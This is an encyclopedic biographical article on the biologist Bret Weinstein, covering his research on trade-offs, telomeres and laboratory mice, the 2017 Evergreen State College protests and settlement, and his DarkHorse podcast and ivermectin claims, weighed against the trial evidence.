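# Bret Weinstein: evolutionary biologist, Evergreen professor and DarkHorse podcaster

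## Education, doctorate and the years at Evergreen

Bret Weinstein (born February 21, 1969, in Los Angeles) is an American evolutionary biologist, podcaster and author who taught until 2017 at The Evergreen State College, a public liberal arts college in Olympia, Washington. He earned a degree in biology from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1993, joined the Evergreen faculty in 2002 and earned his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2009. A campus dispute about race made him nationally known in 2017, and he and his wife, the biologist Heather Heying, resigned that September. Both held visiting fellowships at Princeton University from 2019 to 2021. He started the DarkHorse podcast in June 2019, and the couple published *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century* in 2021.

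### Selection, trade-offs and ageing

Much of Weinstein's scientific work concerns the limits of natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that raise reproductive success become more common over generations. Selection can only work on differences that already exist. In an example from JoVE, a publisher of science teaching material, a population of birds cannot evolve faster flight unless some birds already fly faster than others and pass the difference on.

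Selection also acts on whole organisms, whose traits depend on one another. In a trade-off, improving one useful trait worsens another. The ostrich's long legs and large body make it a fast runner but prevent it from flying. Some trade-offs come from limited resources, since an animal can't use the same energy both to grow large and to produce offspring. Others come from design, because a limb proportioned for force moves more slowly.

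Senescence is the decline of the body with age. An animal that stayed young could go on breeding, but natural selection acts only weakly against heritable defects that appear late in life. If accidents, predators and infections kill a tenth of all adults each year, whatever their age, only about 12 per cent survive twenty years. A defect that does its damage in the twenty-first year then harms few of its carriers, and those few have already had most of their young. The biologist Rose (2009) attributes ageing to this weakening of selection during adult life and treats accumulated damage as a secondary mechanism.

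### Santa Cruz and Michigan

Weinstein began his studies at the University of Pennsylvania. In his first year he wrote to the student newspaper condemning the sexual harassment of strippers at a fraternity party, was harassed over the letter, and transferred to Santa Cruz. He studied under Robert Trivers as an undergraduate, according to *Bret Weinstein*, a short profile on Edge. Trivers had shown in 1971 how selection can favour helping an unrelated individual who is likely to return the help. Richard D. Alexander, who supervised Weinstein's doctorate at Michigan, applied similar reasoning to human morality.

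His dissertation, *Evolutionary Trade-Offs: Emergent Constraints and Their Adaptive Consequences*, dates from 2009. The title fits his Edge profile, which describes his research as concerning trade-offs that force selection to balance competing values in habitats that fluctuate or vary from place to place. The profile lists ageing and moral self-sacrifice among his subjects, along with two older puzzles. One is the gradient in species diversity, with far more species in the tropics than nearer the poles. The other is the lek paradox. In some species, males gather at a display ground, or lek, and give their young nothing but genes. If females in every generation choose the males with the best genes, the inferior versions should die out and choosing should no longer bring any benefit, yet females go on choosing. A trade-off can in principle preserve the variation, because if the best build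 for a wet year is a poor one for a dry year, no single build stays ahead for long.

Bret Weinstein's website credits him with a new Darwinian framework based on design trade-offs and with important discoveries about cancer, senescence and self-sacrifice. Trade-offs were a central subject in biology long before he wrote about them, so any novelty must be in how he applied them. He published one application, on ageing, with Deborah Ciszek in 2002, and another, on morality, in 2005.

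### A theory of moral commitment

In *The better angels of our nature* (2005), Weinstein and fellow biologist David Lahti examined why people tend to regard moral rules as absolute yet keep them only some of the time. A common explanation is weakness, since it is hard to sacrifice oneself or to give up a benefit now for a larger one later. Lahti and Weinstein argued that weakness could not fully explain the pattern. If moral conduct always lowered reproductive success, selection would have reduced it, and if it always raised reproductive success, everyone would comply by now. They concluded that selection had favoured moral deliberation, the capacity to judge how much to give the group in the circumstances.

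Lahti and Weinstein started from Alexander's view that other groups of humans became the chief threat to early humans. People who cannot survive alone have a stake in their group's survival, but they also compete with its other members. Lahti and Weinstein defined group stability as a group's likelihood of persisting relative to its rivals. They proposed that sacrifice for the group benefits an individual most when stability is low, and called this stability-dependent cooperation.

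They illustrated the idea with a boat race. The first boat takes half the prize money, the second takes half of what remains, and so on. Each boat's winnings are divided the same way, with half going to the rower in the first seat, half of the rest to the rower in the second, and so on. A rower in seat *s* of the boat that finishes in place *b* therefore receives (1/2)^(b+s) of the purse, or a quarter for the front seat of the winning boat and one thirty-second for its fourth seat. Rowers may push a crewmate out of a better seat, but not while rowing. Moving up one seat doubles a rower's share, and so does gaining one place in the race. A crew that has fallen behind can still gain places and would lose more by fighting, so its members keep rowing. A boat with a safe lead has no places left to gain, so the rower in its fourth seat can earn more only by taking the third.

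A group whose members cooperate less whenever things go well is vulnerable, because an attack or a shortage may come before they can return to their duties. Members may also undercut one another in a race to the bottom that they would all like to stop, but anyone who stopped alone would lose out. Lahti and Weinstein suggested that two features of morality slow this decline: people experience moral rules as permanent and binding, and their moral habits, once formed, change slowly. On this account, the apparent absoluteness of moral rules helps protect the group from these dangers.

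The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. It predicts that patriotism will be strongest when a nation is under threat, that members of struggling groups will be more generous to one another than members of secure ones, and that leaders will exaggerate outside threats because they have the most to lose from infighting. It also predicts that a measure of perceived stability will explain some of the variation in moral intuitions between cultures, 39 to 44 per cent of which one earlier study had left unexplained.

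The theory would be difficult to test. When a group seems doomed, its members may do best to leave, which reverses the main prediction for such groups. A person who neglects the nation may also be serving a union or an ethnic group. Lahti and Weinstein acknowledged both complications, but together they let the theory fit almost any pattern of loyalty unless a researcher decides beforehand which group counts and where collapse begins.

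### Teaching at Evergreen

Weinstein had been teaching at Evergreen for seven years by the time he finished his doctorate. Students at the college typically enrol in a single full-time programme rather than separate courses. Teachers from different disciplines often plan and teach a programme together, and it may run for two or three quarters. They write narrative evaluations instead of giving grades. A professor spends much of the week with one group of students, so a dispute with a professor can take up much of those students' education. According to a biography in Inference, a science review, Weinstein's project during these years was the evolutionary significance of human consciousness.

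Evergreen had about 4,500 students in 2017, some 29 per cent of them not white. The college had long been known for left-wing politics, and Weinstein also described himself as left-wing. His quarrel with colleagues began over how the college should pursue racial equity.

That question had been urgent since May 2015, when an Olympia police officer shot two young Black men who had allegedly stolen beer and attacked him with a skateboard. The shooting partly paralysed one of them. Prosecutors did not charge the officer, and a court convicted both men. *Go Back to the Zoo*, a June 2017 report in the Seattle newspaper The Stranger, calls the case a turning point for racial tensions in the city. Some Evergreen students supported the two men. In September 2016, two students took the stage at the college's opening ceremony with a sign accusing Evergreen of profiting from diversity while neglecting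 Black students.

In November a college committee of 27 faculty and students published an equity plan that called for more diverse hiring, changes to the curriculum and a vice president for equity. Weinstein emailed all staff and faculty that the plan would not benefit students of colour, and accused the committee of imposing a "de facto hierarchy based on skin color". Naima Lowe, a media arts teacher who sat on the committee, told The Stranger that people use such language to invalidate women and people of colour.

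The sharpest disagreement was over hiring. In the PBS NewsHour report *Evergreen copes with fallout months after Day of Absence sparked national debate*, Feliciano and Green recorded Weinstein's objection that it was preposterous to value a racial viewpoint on organic chemistry above skill in explaining a difficult concept. Anne Fischel, Zoltán Grossman and Lin Nelson, two Evergreen teachers and an emeritus colleague, described the proposal differently in HuffPost, calling it a mild suggestion that the college recruit people of any race who knew how to teach about race.

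### The Day of Absence

Evergreen had held its Day of Absence, an idea taken from a play, since the 1970s. Students, faculty and staff of colour who wished to take part left campus for a day to talk about race, and their absence was meant to show how much the college owed them. White participants attended workshops on campus. A Day of Presence then brought everyone together.

The organisers swapped the two locations for April 12, 2017, and asked white participants to go off campus. Rashida Love, who directed the college's multicultural advising service, told Feliciano and Green that a planning committee of forty, including white members, had made the change. She said that in the months after the 2016 presidential election, people had torn down flyers for programmes for Black, transgender and undocumented students, and racist graffiti had appeared. The committee wanted students of colour to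 see that they belonged on the campus.

Weinstein wrote to Love in March. He did not object to a group choosing to stay away to make a point, which he called a forceful call to consciousness, but he described a group encouraging another group to go away as "a show of force, and an act of oppression in and of itself". He declined to stay away. Love replied that participation was voluntary and invited him to discuss it in person, an offer she said he never took up.

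There is strong evidence that the event was voluntary. In HuffPost, Fischel, Grossman and Nelson quote the campus announcement that people could choose how and where to participate. The off-campus venue, a church, held 200 people, fewer than one in ten of the college's roughly 2,800 white students. It filled up, and Love told The Stranger that the organisers had to turn people away.

Weinstein nevertheless told Feliciano and Green that he felt pressure from the administration to take part. His critics concede that some faculty stayed off campus or suggested that their white students do so, but attribute this partly to guilt and partly to confusion that Weinstein had caused. The organisers' reply refutes the later claim that Evergreen forced white people to leave, but it does not fully answer the letter, which objected to encouraging them to leave. A reader can accept that nobody was forced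 and still disagree with Weinstein, or with Love, about whether a public college should ask people to stay away because of their race.

### The protests of May 2017

The day passed without a confrontation, which came six weeks later, after a separate incident. In mid-May, campus police took two Black students from their dormitory late at night for questioning over another student's complaint. Kozak-Gilroy's (2017) timeline in the student newspaper lists this among the immediate causes of the protests. For many of the protesters, Weinstein was one of several grievances.

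On the morning of May 23, students interrupted his class to confront him about his emails. They called him a racist, and some demanded that he resign or be fired. Someone called the campus police, who asked the county sheriff for support. Protesters formed a ring around the students of colour who were talking with Weinstein. According to Kozak-Gilroy, an officer shoved his way through the ring and hurt two students.

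Reports from the time indicate that this confrontation took place in Weinstein's classroom, though some later accounts place it in a public park. Svrluga and Heim, in *Evergreen State, caught up in racial turmoil, remains closed*, wrote for the Washington Post that protesters burst into his class. Feliciano and Green put the confrontation in his classroom, and the involvement of campus police fits a campus building. Weinstein met his students in a park in town afterward, when the chief of the campus police had advised him to stay away for his own safety.

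On May 24 protesters occupied the office of the college's president, George Bridges, blocked the exits and kept administrators and union negotiators in a meeting for several hours. Weinstein described this as kidnapping and mob rule. Bridges vigorously denied it, and Fischel, Grossman and Nelson, who witnessed the negotiations, also rejected the description. But the student newspaper reported that the exits were blocked, which makes it hard to conclude that everyone in the building was free to go.

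The students demanded in writing that the college suspend Weinstein without pay, fire a student conduct official and a police officer, disarm the campus police, and train all staff in cultural competency. Bridges replied publicly on May 26 in *George Bridges Statement in Response to Student Demands Delivered in the Longhouse* (Bridges, 2017). He thanked the students for their courage and conceded that the college's work on equity had fallen short. He promised annual mandatory training for faculty, a new equity centre and a full-time officer to handle discrimination complaints. He refused to disarm the police or to fire any employee on request, and said that every member of the college must be free to express their views.

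That same day Weinstein appeared on Tucker Carlson's Fox News programme, under a banner stating that Evergreen had ordered all white people to leave campus "or else". The claim was false, and his critics in HuffPost fault him for not correcting it. He and Heying told the Chronicle of Higher Education that Fox went against their left-leaning values but that defending free speech mattered more.

Other people suffered most from what followed. Internet users published students' personal details, and students, staff and faculty received racist abuse and death threats. One Black faculty member got forty to fifty hate messages a day after a far-right commentator posted her contact information. Strangers found the address and telephone number of Love's parents. On June 1 a caller told the county's emergency line that he was on his way to the campus with a handgun to kill as many people as he could.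 The college closed, and for three days classes met in parks, cafes and professors' homes, Long reported in the Seattle Times article *Evergreen State College reopens; threat deemed not credible*. Police later charged a New Jersey man. A right-wing group, Patriot Prayer, rallied on campus on June 15, and the college moved its graduation to a stadium in Tacoma.

Weinstein asked his Twitter followers to stop publishing protesters' details and said that his own family and students had received threats. When Feliciano and Green asked whether he felt responsible for the reaction, he said that he wished it had not happened but that the people whose bigotry he had exposed were to blame. Colleagues thought he should have foreseen the reaction, and Julie Levin Russo, who taught digital media, called for his resignation for that reason.

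Some students also defended Weinstein, or at least objected to how he was treated. Seventeen signed an open letter condemning what they saw as a witch-hunt and complaining of vigilante action on campus. A group of students had in fact begun to patrol with baseball bats, which Fischel, Grossman and Nelson call counterproductive and attribute to fear after the June threat. Odette Finn, a multiracial student of both Weinstein and Heying, told Feliciano and Green that he was not a racist and that fellow students treated her as a traitor for opposing the protesters' methods. Few faculty members supported him publicly. Quillette's *Will Evergreen Mob Target Next* (2018), an article strongly on his side, counts one other professor out of 223.

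### The settlement and the external review

On July 31 Weinstein and Heying filed a tort claim, the formal demand for damages required before suing the state. They sought $3.85 million and alleged that the college had failed to protect its employees from racial hostility and threats of violence. The parties settled on September 15. Citing the college's email to staff, Spegman (2017) reported in *Evergreen settles with Weinstein, professor at the center of campus protests* that the couple would receive $450,000 plus $50,000 towards their legal fees, and that both had resigned that day. The common figure of $250,000 each is half of the $500,000 total, which was about 13 per cent of the amount they had claimed.

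The college admitted no liability and said it was settling to avoid years of expensive litigation. It maintained that the Day of Absence had not been discriminatory and that it had taken reasonable steps to calm the protests and keep people safe. No court ever tested the allegations, and the payment shows little about their merit, because the college also settled with Naima Lowe, one of Weinstein's leading opponents, who had claimed discrimination and a hostile work environment. The Chronicle, a local newspaper, reported in *Another Evergreen Professor Resigns in the Wake of Campus Tensions and Protests* that Lowe received $240,000 and resigned in December.

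In April 2018, an external panel published its review of the college's response to the protests. *Evergreen Looks in the Mirror and Says It's OK* (2018), a hostile Angry Bear blog post by someone who writes as a member of the college, reports that the panel approved of the administration's handling of the protests, judged that the viral videos misrepresented events, and found that Weinstein had taken advantage of the protests to promote his views in right-wing media. According to the post, the panel also linked the bad publicity to a large fall in enrolment and recommended that the college continue its equity measures.

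Bridges had nominated the panel's members himself, subject to the trustees' approval. *Profs claim Evergreen State report whitewashed campus meltdown*, from the conservative news site Campus Reform, reports that several faculty members and a former administrator disputed the panel's independence for that reason. The blog post at Angry Bear adds that the panel interviewed only a few approved informants and passed over the vigilante activity, and that activists had posted most of the videos themselves because they were proud of what they had done. That last point counts against the idea that hostile outsiders invented the scenes, although an accurate clip can still mislead about what came before it. Love told Feliciano and Green that she could see why the footage looked like intolerance to strangers, but that it left out the years in which students had taken their complaints through the proper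 channels.

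## His theory of ageing and the dispute over laboratory mice

Weinstein's best-known scientific work is a paper on ageing that he wrote with Deborah Ciszek while he was a graduate student. It connects the limit on how many times most cells can divide to an evolutionary explanation of why bodies decline. It also led him to claim that the mice in most laboratories are abnormal and that drug tests on them give misleading results.

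### Telomeres and the limit on cell division

A telomere is a repeated DNA sequence that caps the end of a chromosome. In most human body cells, it shortens with each division. The enzyme telomerase can lengthen it, but in humans it does so mainly in stem cells and the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. In 1961, Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead showed that normal body cells in a dish divide only a limited number of times. This Hayflick limit arises because a telomere that has become too short triggers the cell's response to broken DNA, which halts division.

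Some researchers thought the limit defended against cancer, since a runaway line of cells would use up its telomeres and stop. Others thought it caused ageing, since tissues need new cells to repair themselves. In *The Prediction and the DISC*, a 2020 episode of his brother Eric's podcast The Portal, Weinstein recalled that he connected the two ideas when a student of cancer spoke at one of Richard Alexander's seminars, and said that nobody else in the room could follow him.

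The connection was exciting because of a theory that George Williams had published in 1957. Many genes have more than one effect, which biologists call pleiotropy. Williams argued that because selection is weak late in life, it will spread a gene that helps an animal breed when young even if the same gene harms it later. This theory, known as antagonistic pleiotropy, explains why selection would favour some harmful genes rather than just fail to remove them. It fits the long lives of animals that can fly from danger or shelter in a shell. But according to Weinstein, biologists had not found a gene that worked this way in four decades.

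### The reserve-capacity hypothesis

In *The reserve-capacity hypothesis* (2002), Weinstein and Ciszek proposed that telomeres supply the missing mechanism. They argued that the limit telomeres place on cell division in vertebrates stops tumours but also wears tissues down, because exhausted cell lines no longer provide replacements. Selection can shift the balance by changing the telomere length that offspring inherit. Longer telomeres leave more capacity for repair and delay the decline, but they let a tumour grow further.

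Smoom, May and colleagues (2023), in *Telomouse*, measured a median telomere length of 6,500 base pairs, or DNA letters, in a sample of human blood, and estimated that cells stop dividing when a telomere falls to about 1,000. In engineered mouse cells, they recorded losses of roughly 50 to 170 base pairs per division. For illustration, suppose a human cell loses 100 per division, which leaves it (6,500 − 1,000) ÷ 100 = 55 divisions. If a mutation makes it multiply without restraint after 35 of them, the remaining 20 doublings produce about a million cells, weighing roughly a milligram. Had the telomere started 2,000 base pairs longer, the cell would have 40 doublings left, enough for a trillion cells and a tumour of about a kilogram, but healthy tissue would also have had 20 more rounds of repair.

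Real cancers often get round the limit by making telomerase, so it is an obstacle to a tumour and not a guarantee against one.

The best balance depends on how many animals die of outside causes such as predators, accidents and hunger. If most die young, selection against ageing is weak and the balance moves towards shorter telomeres. If few die of these causes, many animals live long enough for repair to matter, so selection favours longer telomeres. The species then ages more slowly but develops more tumours.

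Weinstein and Ciszek also proposed that the body declines because some cells die without replacement and tissues become disordered. In their account, the disorder arises because what a cell becomes depends on information about its position. Losing some of that information leads to further loss, so ageing speeds up. In species that breed repeatedly, selection should make the organs age at similar rates, since a durable liver is of little use to an animal whose lungs have failed. Telomeres start to shorten early in development, but the hypothesis places the onset of decline at about the usual age of first reproduction.

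### The argument about laboratory mice

Laboratory mice were a problem for the theory because they have telomeres several times as long as human ones but live for only about two years. Weinstein concluded that the problem was with the mice rather than the theory. He found that laboratories across the United States got their mice from one supplier, the Jackson Laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, and suspected that life in its colonies had changed the animals.

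Breeders retire their mice at about eight months because younger mice produce more pups for the same food. A mouse's health after retirement therefore has no effect on selection. Tumours have little time to start and grow in eight months, especially in a small animal with few cells, so a breeding mouse gains almost nothing from resisting them. It benefits much more from tissues that stay young enough to keep producing litters. Weinstein and Ciszek argued that over many generations mice with longer telomeres would leave more offspring and take over the colony.

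If so, the mice are poor stand-ins for people in safety tests. They would get cancer too easily, so the tests would overstate the risk of tumours. They would also repair damaged tissue too well, so a drug that slowly poisons the body could look harmless.

A patent application, *Method of breeding laboratory animals to optimize tumor suppression and tissue repair*, sets out the same argument and claims priority from a provisional filing of June 19, 2000. Its main remedy is to retire each breeding animal on a randomly chosen date. It also proposes testing each substance on two populations with different telomeres, one suited to revealing cancer and the other to revealing tissue damage.

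The case against the mice depends on four claims, about a trade-off, the length of telomeres, the cause of that length and a consequence for medicine. The evidence is considerably stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Evidence for the trade-off

The best evidence on repair comes from an engineered mouse. Smoom and colleagues changed a single amino acid in RTEL1, a protein that helps regulate telomere length, and bred the altered mice until their telomeres were about as long as human ones. These "Telomice" were fertile and looked healthy, but they differed from ordinary mice after the researchers gave them a chemical that damages the lining of the colon and let them recover for a day. Telomice then had about three dividing cells in each crypt, one of the small pits where the lining renews itself, compared with about six in ordinary mice.

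Hu, Rowe and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in the liver. For *Human-length Telomeres Limit Regeneration of Liver Epithelial Cells in Mice*, they removed part of the liver from Telomice and ordinary mice. Liver and bile-duct cells multiplied less in the Telomice, which also showed more signs of DNA damage. So short telomeres do limit repair, at least when a tissue has to grow back quickly.

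Telomere shortening protects against cancer only up to a point. Biologists generally interpret the short telomeres of large, long-lived species as a defence against cancer, according to Pepke and Limborg (2026), in *Disentangling the paradox of inbreeding and telomere dynamics*. Within a population, however, researchers have linked both unusually long and unusually short telomeres to cancer. A chromosome that has lost its cap can fuse with another, which makes the genome unstable.

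Comparisons between species also seem to conflict with the hypothesis. Long-lived animals tend to have short telomeres, but they should have long ones if a safe life favours them. Body size could explain this, because a large animal has more cells in which a tumour might begin and so needs stronger protection. A fair test would compare species of similar size that face different dangers.

How mice age is a harder problem for the theory. In *The house mouse maintains constant telomere length throughout life*, Smoom, Lichtental and colleagues (2025) tracked telomeres in the blood and tails of ordinary house mice and two engineered strains with shorter telomeres. Telomeres did not shorten with age in any of the three. Telomerase is active in most mouse tissues, and the researchers ruled out general telomere shortening as a cause of ageing in blood and tail. Weinstein could answer that captive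 breeding disabled the mechanism, as he and Ciszek said of laboratory mice in 2002. But the engineered strains' short telomeres also stayed constant, so length alone can't explain the difference between mice and people.

Cells therefore face a trade-off between keeping spare divisions for repair and limiting division, which can restrain tumours. The larger claim that telomeres set the pace of ageing across the vertebrates has much weaker support.

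### How long are mouse telomeres?

In *Wild-derived inbred mouse strains have short telomeres* (2000), Michael Hemann and Carol Greider compared established laboratory strains with strains that breeders had recently derived from wild mice. Hemann was then a graduate student of Greider, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of telomerase. They found that the recent strains had considerably shorter telomeres, but they found no link between telomere length and lifespan, and concluded that telomeres are not a major factor in how long an animal lives. This neither refutes nor supports Weinstein's theory, under which mice with long telomeres should lose to cancer what they gain in repair.

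The Jackson Laboratory disputes the pattern in *Telomere length in mice* (2020). It says that neither inbreeding nor time in captivity significantly affects telomere length, and that some wild-derived mice have longer telomeres than C57BL/6J, one of the oldest and most widely used strains. The article gives no measurements and cites no study, and the laboratory has an interest in the answer because it distributes mice to researchers around the world. Even if its claims about individual strains are correct, a few wild mice with long telomeres are compatible with a large average difference between wild and laboratory mice.

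Others are confident that the difference is real. *"Normal" Mice Have Normal Telomeres* (2024), a short preprint, treats very long telomeres as a feature of the classical laboratory strains, not of the house mouse as a species. *Premature ageing of lung alveoli and bone marrow cells* describes a strain called CAST/EiJ, which researchers can use if they want mice with human-sized telomeres without having to engineer telomere length. However, Pepke and Limborg's review includes an older experiment in which wild-caught house mice also had long telomeres.

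On balance, Weinstein was right that the common laboratory strains have unusually long telomeres. The size of the difference from wild house mice in general is less certain, because many comparisons involve other species or only one or two strains.

### Did breeding lengthen them?

Pepke and Limborg provide the broadest test so far. They collected 22 studies comparing domesticated or long-captive groups with wild or more recently captive ones. Seventeen linked captivity or domestication to longer telomeres, three found no link and two found the reverse. They could combine the measurements for eight species, and the domesticated groups had longer telomeres by a Hedges' *g* of 2.92, meaning that the averages lay nearly three standard deviations apart. That is a very large effect, but its true size is highly uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 5.12.

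They advise caution for several reasons. Counting studies gives a comparison of two animals the same weight as a comparison of hundreds. Heterogeneity was 99 per cent, so almost all the variation between results came from real differences among the studies rather than sampling error. The smaller or less precise studies tended to report more extreme effects, which can be a sign that null results went unpublished. The uncertainty also grew considerably when the analysis allowed for similarities between related species.

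Both exceptions were rats, but one of the two studies compared a single laboratory rat with a single wild one, and neither study reported a significance test.

Weinstein's argument predicts longer telomeres in captivity, but so do other explanations. Pepke and Limborg suggest plentiful food, relief from the stresses of the wild, and selection for early breeding and fast growth. They also consider that some species may have had long telomeres before domestication. Domesticated strains of brewer's and baker's yeast have longer telomeres than wild ones, and strains that have returned to the wild have shorter telomeres again. Yeast is single-celled and can't get cancer, so a loss of selection against tumours can't explain this pattern. In white-footed mice, an inbred captive stock had longer telomeres than wild-caught animals but an outbred captive stock had shorter ones, so captivity alone isn't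 enough to lengthen telomeres.

Weinstein conceded on The Portal that the breeding rule as the cause of the mice's long telomeres was "still a hypothesis" and that nobody had tested it directly. But he also called it the last hypothesis standing, which was too strong, since other explanations were still plausible in 2026. Someone could test it by founding several colonies from the same wild mice, retiring breeders at eight months in some and much later in others, and measuring telomeres over many generations.

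### The claim about drug safety

The Telomouse experiments give this claim some support. After a poison damaged their colons, mice with ordinary long telomeres recovered better than mice with human-length ones. A drug that injures the gut or liver could therefore seem less harmful in a standard mouse than it would be in a person.

That does not yet show that safety tests have let harmful drugs through, because the gut and liver experiments tested no medicines and made no comparison with patients. There is even less evidence for the other half of the claim, that long telomeres increase cancer risk. In *Modification of the telomerase gene with human regulatory sequences resets mouse telomeres*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues engineered a second kind of mouse, with a telomerase gene under human-like control and telomeres of 10,000 to 12,000 base pairs, compared with 50,000 in ordinary mice. In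 *Unlocking Cellular Aging with HuT mice, mice with Humanized Telomeres*, the team listed as future work an experiment that would induce melanoma in these animals to see whether shorter telomeres protect them. Pepke and Limborg likewise describe the connection between domestication, telomeres and cancer as unexplored.

Weinstein's favourite example is Vioxx, a painkiller that passed its safety tests but turned out to damage the heart. He argued on The Portal that such drugs harm cells throughout the body, and that the damage shows up first in the heart because heart muscle can do little to repair itself. But if heart muscle cells hardly divide, the extra divisions that long telomeres allow should do little to hide heart damage in a mouse.

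*Bret Weinstein, Would-Be Galileo*, a hostile 2024 profile from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, objects that companies also test drugs in people before approval. Weinstein answers that human trials are too short to reveal harm that takes decades to appear, and that researchers rely on short-lived mice to reveal it. He has a point about slow harm, but neither he nor his critics have produced evidence showing which drugs were approved because of the suspected flaw in mouse testing.

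### The dispute with Carol Greider

Weinstein says the prediction about mice was his and that Greider's laboratory confirmed it without giving him credit. In his account on The Portal, he phoned her in the late 1990s, when he was a student she had never met, and asked whether only laboratory mice had very long telomeres. She thought all mice did, but mentioned that animals of another species, from European suppliers, had given different results. Hemann then measured several strains and sent Weinstein an excited email saying the hypothesis was true.

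Weinstein says he asked Greider where the result would be published so that he could cite it, and she told him that the laboratory would keep it "in house". The journal Nature rejected his own paper without review. He sent Greider a copy, which she criticised heavily, and he is almost certain that she was also the anonymous reviewer who later advised Experimental Gerontology against publishing it. The editors published it anyway. When he learned that Hemann and Greider were about to publish their measurements, he asked Greider for authorship or at least an acknowledgement. By his account, she replied that she had searched her email and found no trace of the exchanges he described. He blames himself for first approaching her by telephone.

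This version of Greider's reply comes only from Weinstein. His brother said on the programme that she deserved the chance to rebut the story and that he would love to have her on. Both men said she had earned her Nobel Prize.

According to the McGill profile, however, she had already published the hypothesis before Weinstein thought of it. The profile names no publication. If this refers to the paper of November 2000, the dates count against the claim, provided Weinstein's memory of an email from 1998 or 1999 is correct. The patent filing of June 2000 may also have contained the breeding argument. That would show that the idea was circulating before the paper appeared, but not who had it first.

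Part of the disagreement is about what "the hypothesis" means. Hemann and Greider published the finding that established laboratory strains have longer telomeres than recently wild ones, while Weinstein and Ciszek published an explanation of how breeding could have produced the difference. Greider could have known of odd results in some mice before Weinstein called, as his own story suggests, and he could still have prompted a systematic comparison. Weinstein says he still has Hemann's email and a copy of his own manuscript with Greider's handwritten comments. The email is more important because it could show whether the laboratory was testing his suggestion.

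### Wider claims about evolution

Beyond his work on telomeres, Weinstein said on The Portal that a few bad assumptions had held back evolutionary biology for decades, and that he had worked out what they were. In 2025 he claimed that evolution has a further layer that biologists have not yet recognised.

Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, had dismissed Weinstein's theorising years earlier. Weinstein says Coyne declared "explorer mode", an idea from Weinstein's YouTube channel, to be nonsense. Coyne and Richard Dawkins said Weinstein did not understand natural selection and should submit his ideas to a journal. Weinstein replied that Dawkins had changed the field while publishing hardly any papers, and he counted it as a victory when his critics suggested a book instead.

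His experience with the mouse paper helps explain why he distrusts peer review, but it doesn't answer Coyne, who objected to the ideas themselves. Researchers could at least test the claim about mice by measuring telomeres, and the claim of a further layer of evolution would need a prediction just as easy to check.

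## The DarkHorse podcast and the 2021 book

Weinstein soon reached a far larger audience than his scientific papers had. On June 2, 2017, ten days after students interrupted his class, he appeared on The Joe Rogan Experience, one of the most popular podcasts in the world. That December he discussed biology and culture with the writer Sam Harris on Harris's podcast, Making Sense. He also moderated two debates between Harris and the psychologist Jordan Peterson.

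In May 2018 the New York Times columnist Bari Weiss named Weinstein as a prominent member of the "intellectual dark web". His brother Eric had coined the term, which came to refer to loosely connected commentators who rejected political correctness and left-wing identity politics. Two weeks later Weinstein testified on campus free speech before the House Oversight Committee. From 2019 to 2021 he and Heying held fellowships from Princeton's James Madison Program, which gave the couple an academic affiliation while they built a career in broadcasting.

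### The podcast

DarkHorse began on YouTube in June 2019 with long interviews. The first guest was Andy Ngo, a journalist and critic of left-wing protesters, and the second episode discussed Evergreen. Later guests included Harris, the economist Glenn Loury and the writers Douglas Murray and Coleman Hughes. Heying co-hosts the other main format, a weekly livestream called The Evolutionary Lens. She writes in her newsletter, Natural Selections, that the livestream aims to make the scientific process accessible to anyone, whatever their credentials. The couple discuss science, culture, current events and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

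The podcast had nearly half a million YouTube subscribers in September 2024, according to the McGill profile. That figure leaves out people who listen elsewhere and includes subscribers who rarely watch.

Much of the podcast's visible income comes from advertisements that the hosts read aloud. Sponsors have included a cookware company, a dealer in gold and silver, a maker of fluoride-free toothpaste and a company selling cow colostrum, the first milk after a birth. The colostrum company claimed that its product prevented flu three times as well as the vaccine, until the watchdog Truth in Advertising objected. Weinstein blames commercial interests for distorting medical advice, so it is fair to ask whether income from health products influences what his own programme says about health.

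### Ivermectin

Ivermectin is a cheap antiparasitic drug that doctors have used safely for decades. Early in the pandemic, laboratory tests suggested that it could stop the coronavirus, though at very high concentrations. In June 2021 Weinstein appeared on what Rogan called an emergency podcast with Pierre Kory, a physician who promoted the drug. Weinstein said there that ivermectin alone was "good enough to end the pandemic at any point". He has also called it "a near-perfect COVID prophylactic", or preventive drug.

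The next day, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that ivermectin was 86 per cent effective at preventing infection. He said this was enough to drive the virus to extinction because each infected person passed it to only slightly more than two others. He was taking the drug instead of a vaccine, and described a dose of about 15 milligrams a week for someone his size. He added that he was not a medical doctor and that he worried about the long-term effects because people had not historically taken ivermectin every week.

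Even if the figure was right, the conclusion required an enormous campaign. If each case leads to 2.2 others, an epidemic shrinks once protection blocks more than 1 − 1/2.2, or about 55 per cent, of infections. A drug that is 86 per cent effective would achieve that if 63 per cent of people took it every week. For the Delta variant, which was already spreading in June 2021 and causes about five new infections per case in a population without immunity, 93 per cent of people would need to take it.

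The figure came from a 2021 review by Andrew Bryant, Tess Lawrie and colleagues, who pooled three prevention trials with 738 participants in total and rated the evidence as low-certainty. That July, a preprint site withdrew one of the trials, an Egyptian study, after a reader found copied text and suspicious data in it.

Large randomised trials later tested ivermectin as a treatment:

| Trial | Participants in the comparison | Result with ivermectin | Result without it |
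|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, Brazil (2022) | 1,358 | 14.7% needed hospital care or prolonged emergency observation | 16.3% |
| ACTIV-6, United States (2022) | 1,591 | Median recovery in 12 days; 10 people admitted to hospital or dead | 13 days; 9 people |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose for six days (2023) | 1,206 | Median recovery in 11 days | 11 days |

In TOGETHER the relative risk was 0.90, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.70 to 1.16, so the result was consistent with either a modest benefit or a small harm. Supporters of ivermectin objected that the dose was too low, but patients who took a higher dose for longer in the second ACTIV-6 comparison did not recover faster. The most favourable result from a large trial came from PRINCIPLE, a British study in which people on ivermectin recovered about two days sooner. However, they knew what they were taking, which can affect when people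 report feeling well, and the drug did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths.

None of these trials gave healthy people a weekly dose, so they did not directly test Weinstein's 86 per cent figure. No large trial has confirmed it. A drug that stopped nearly all infections would probably help people in the first days of illness more than these trials found.

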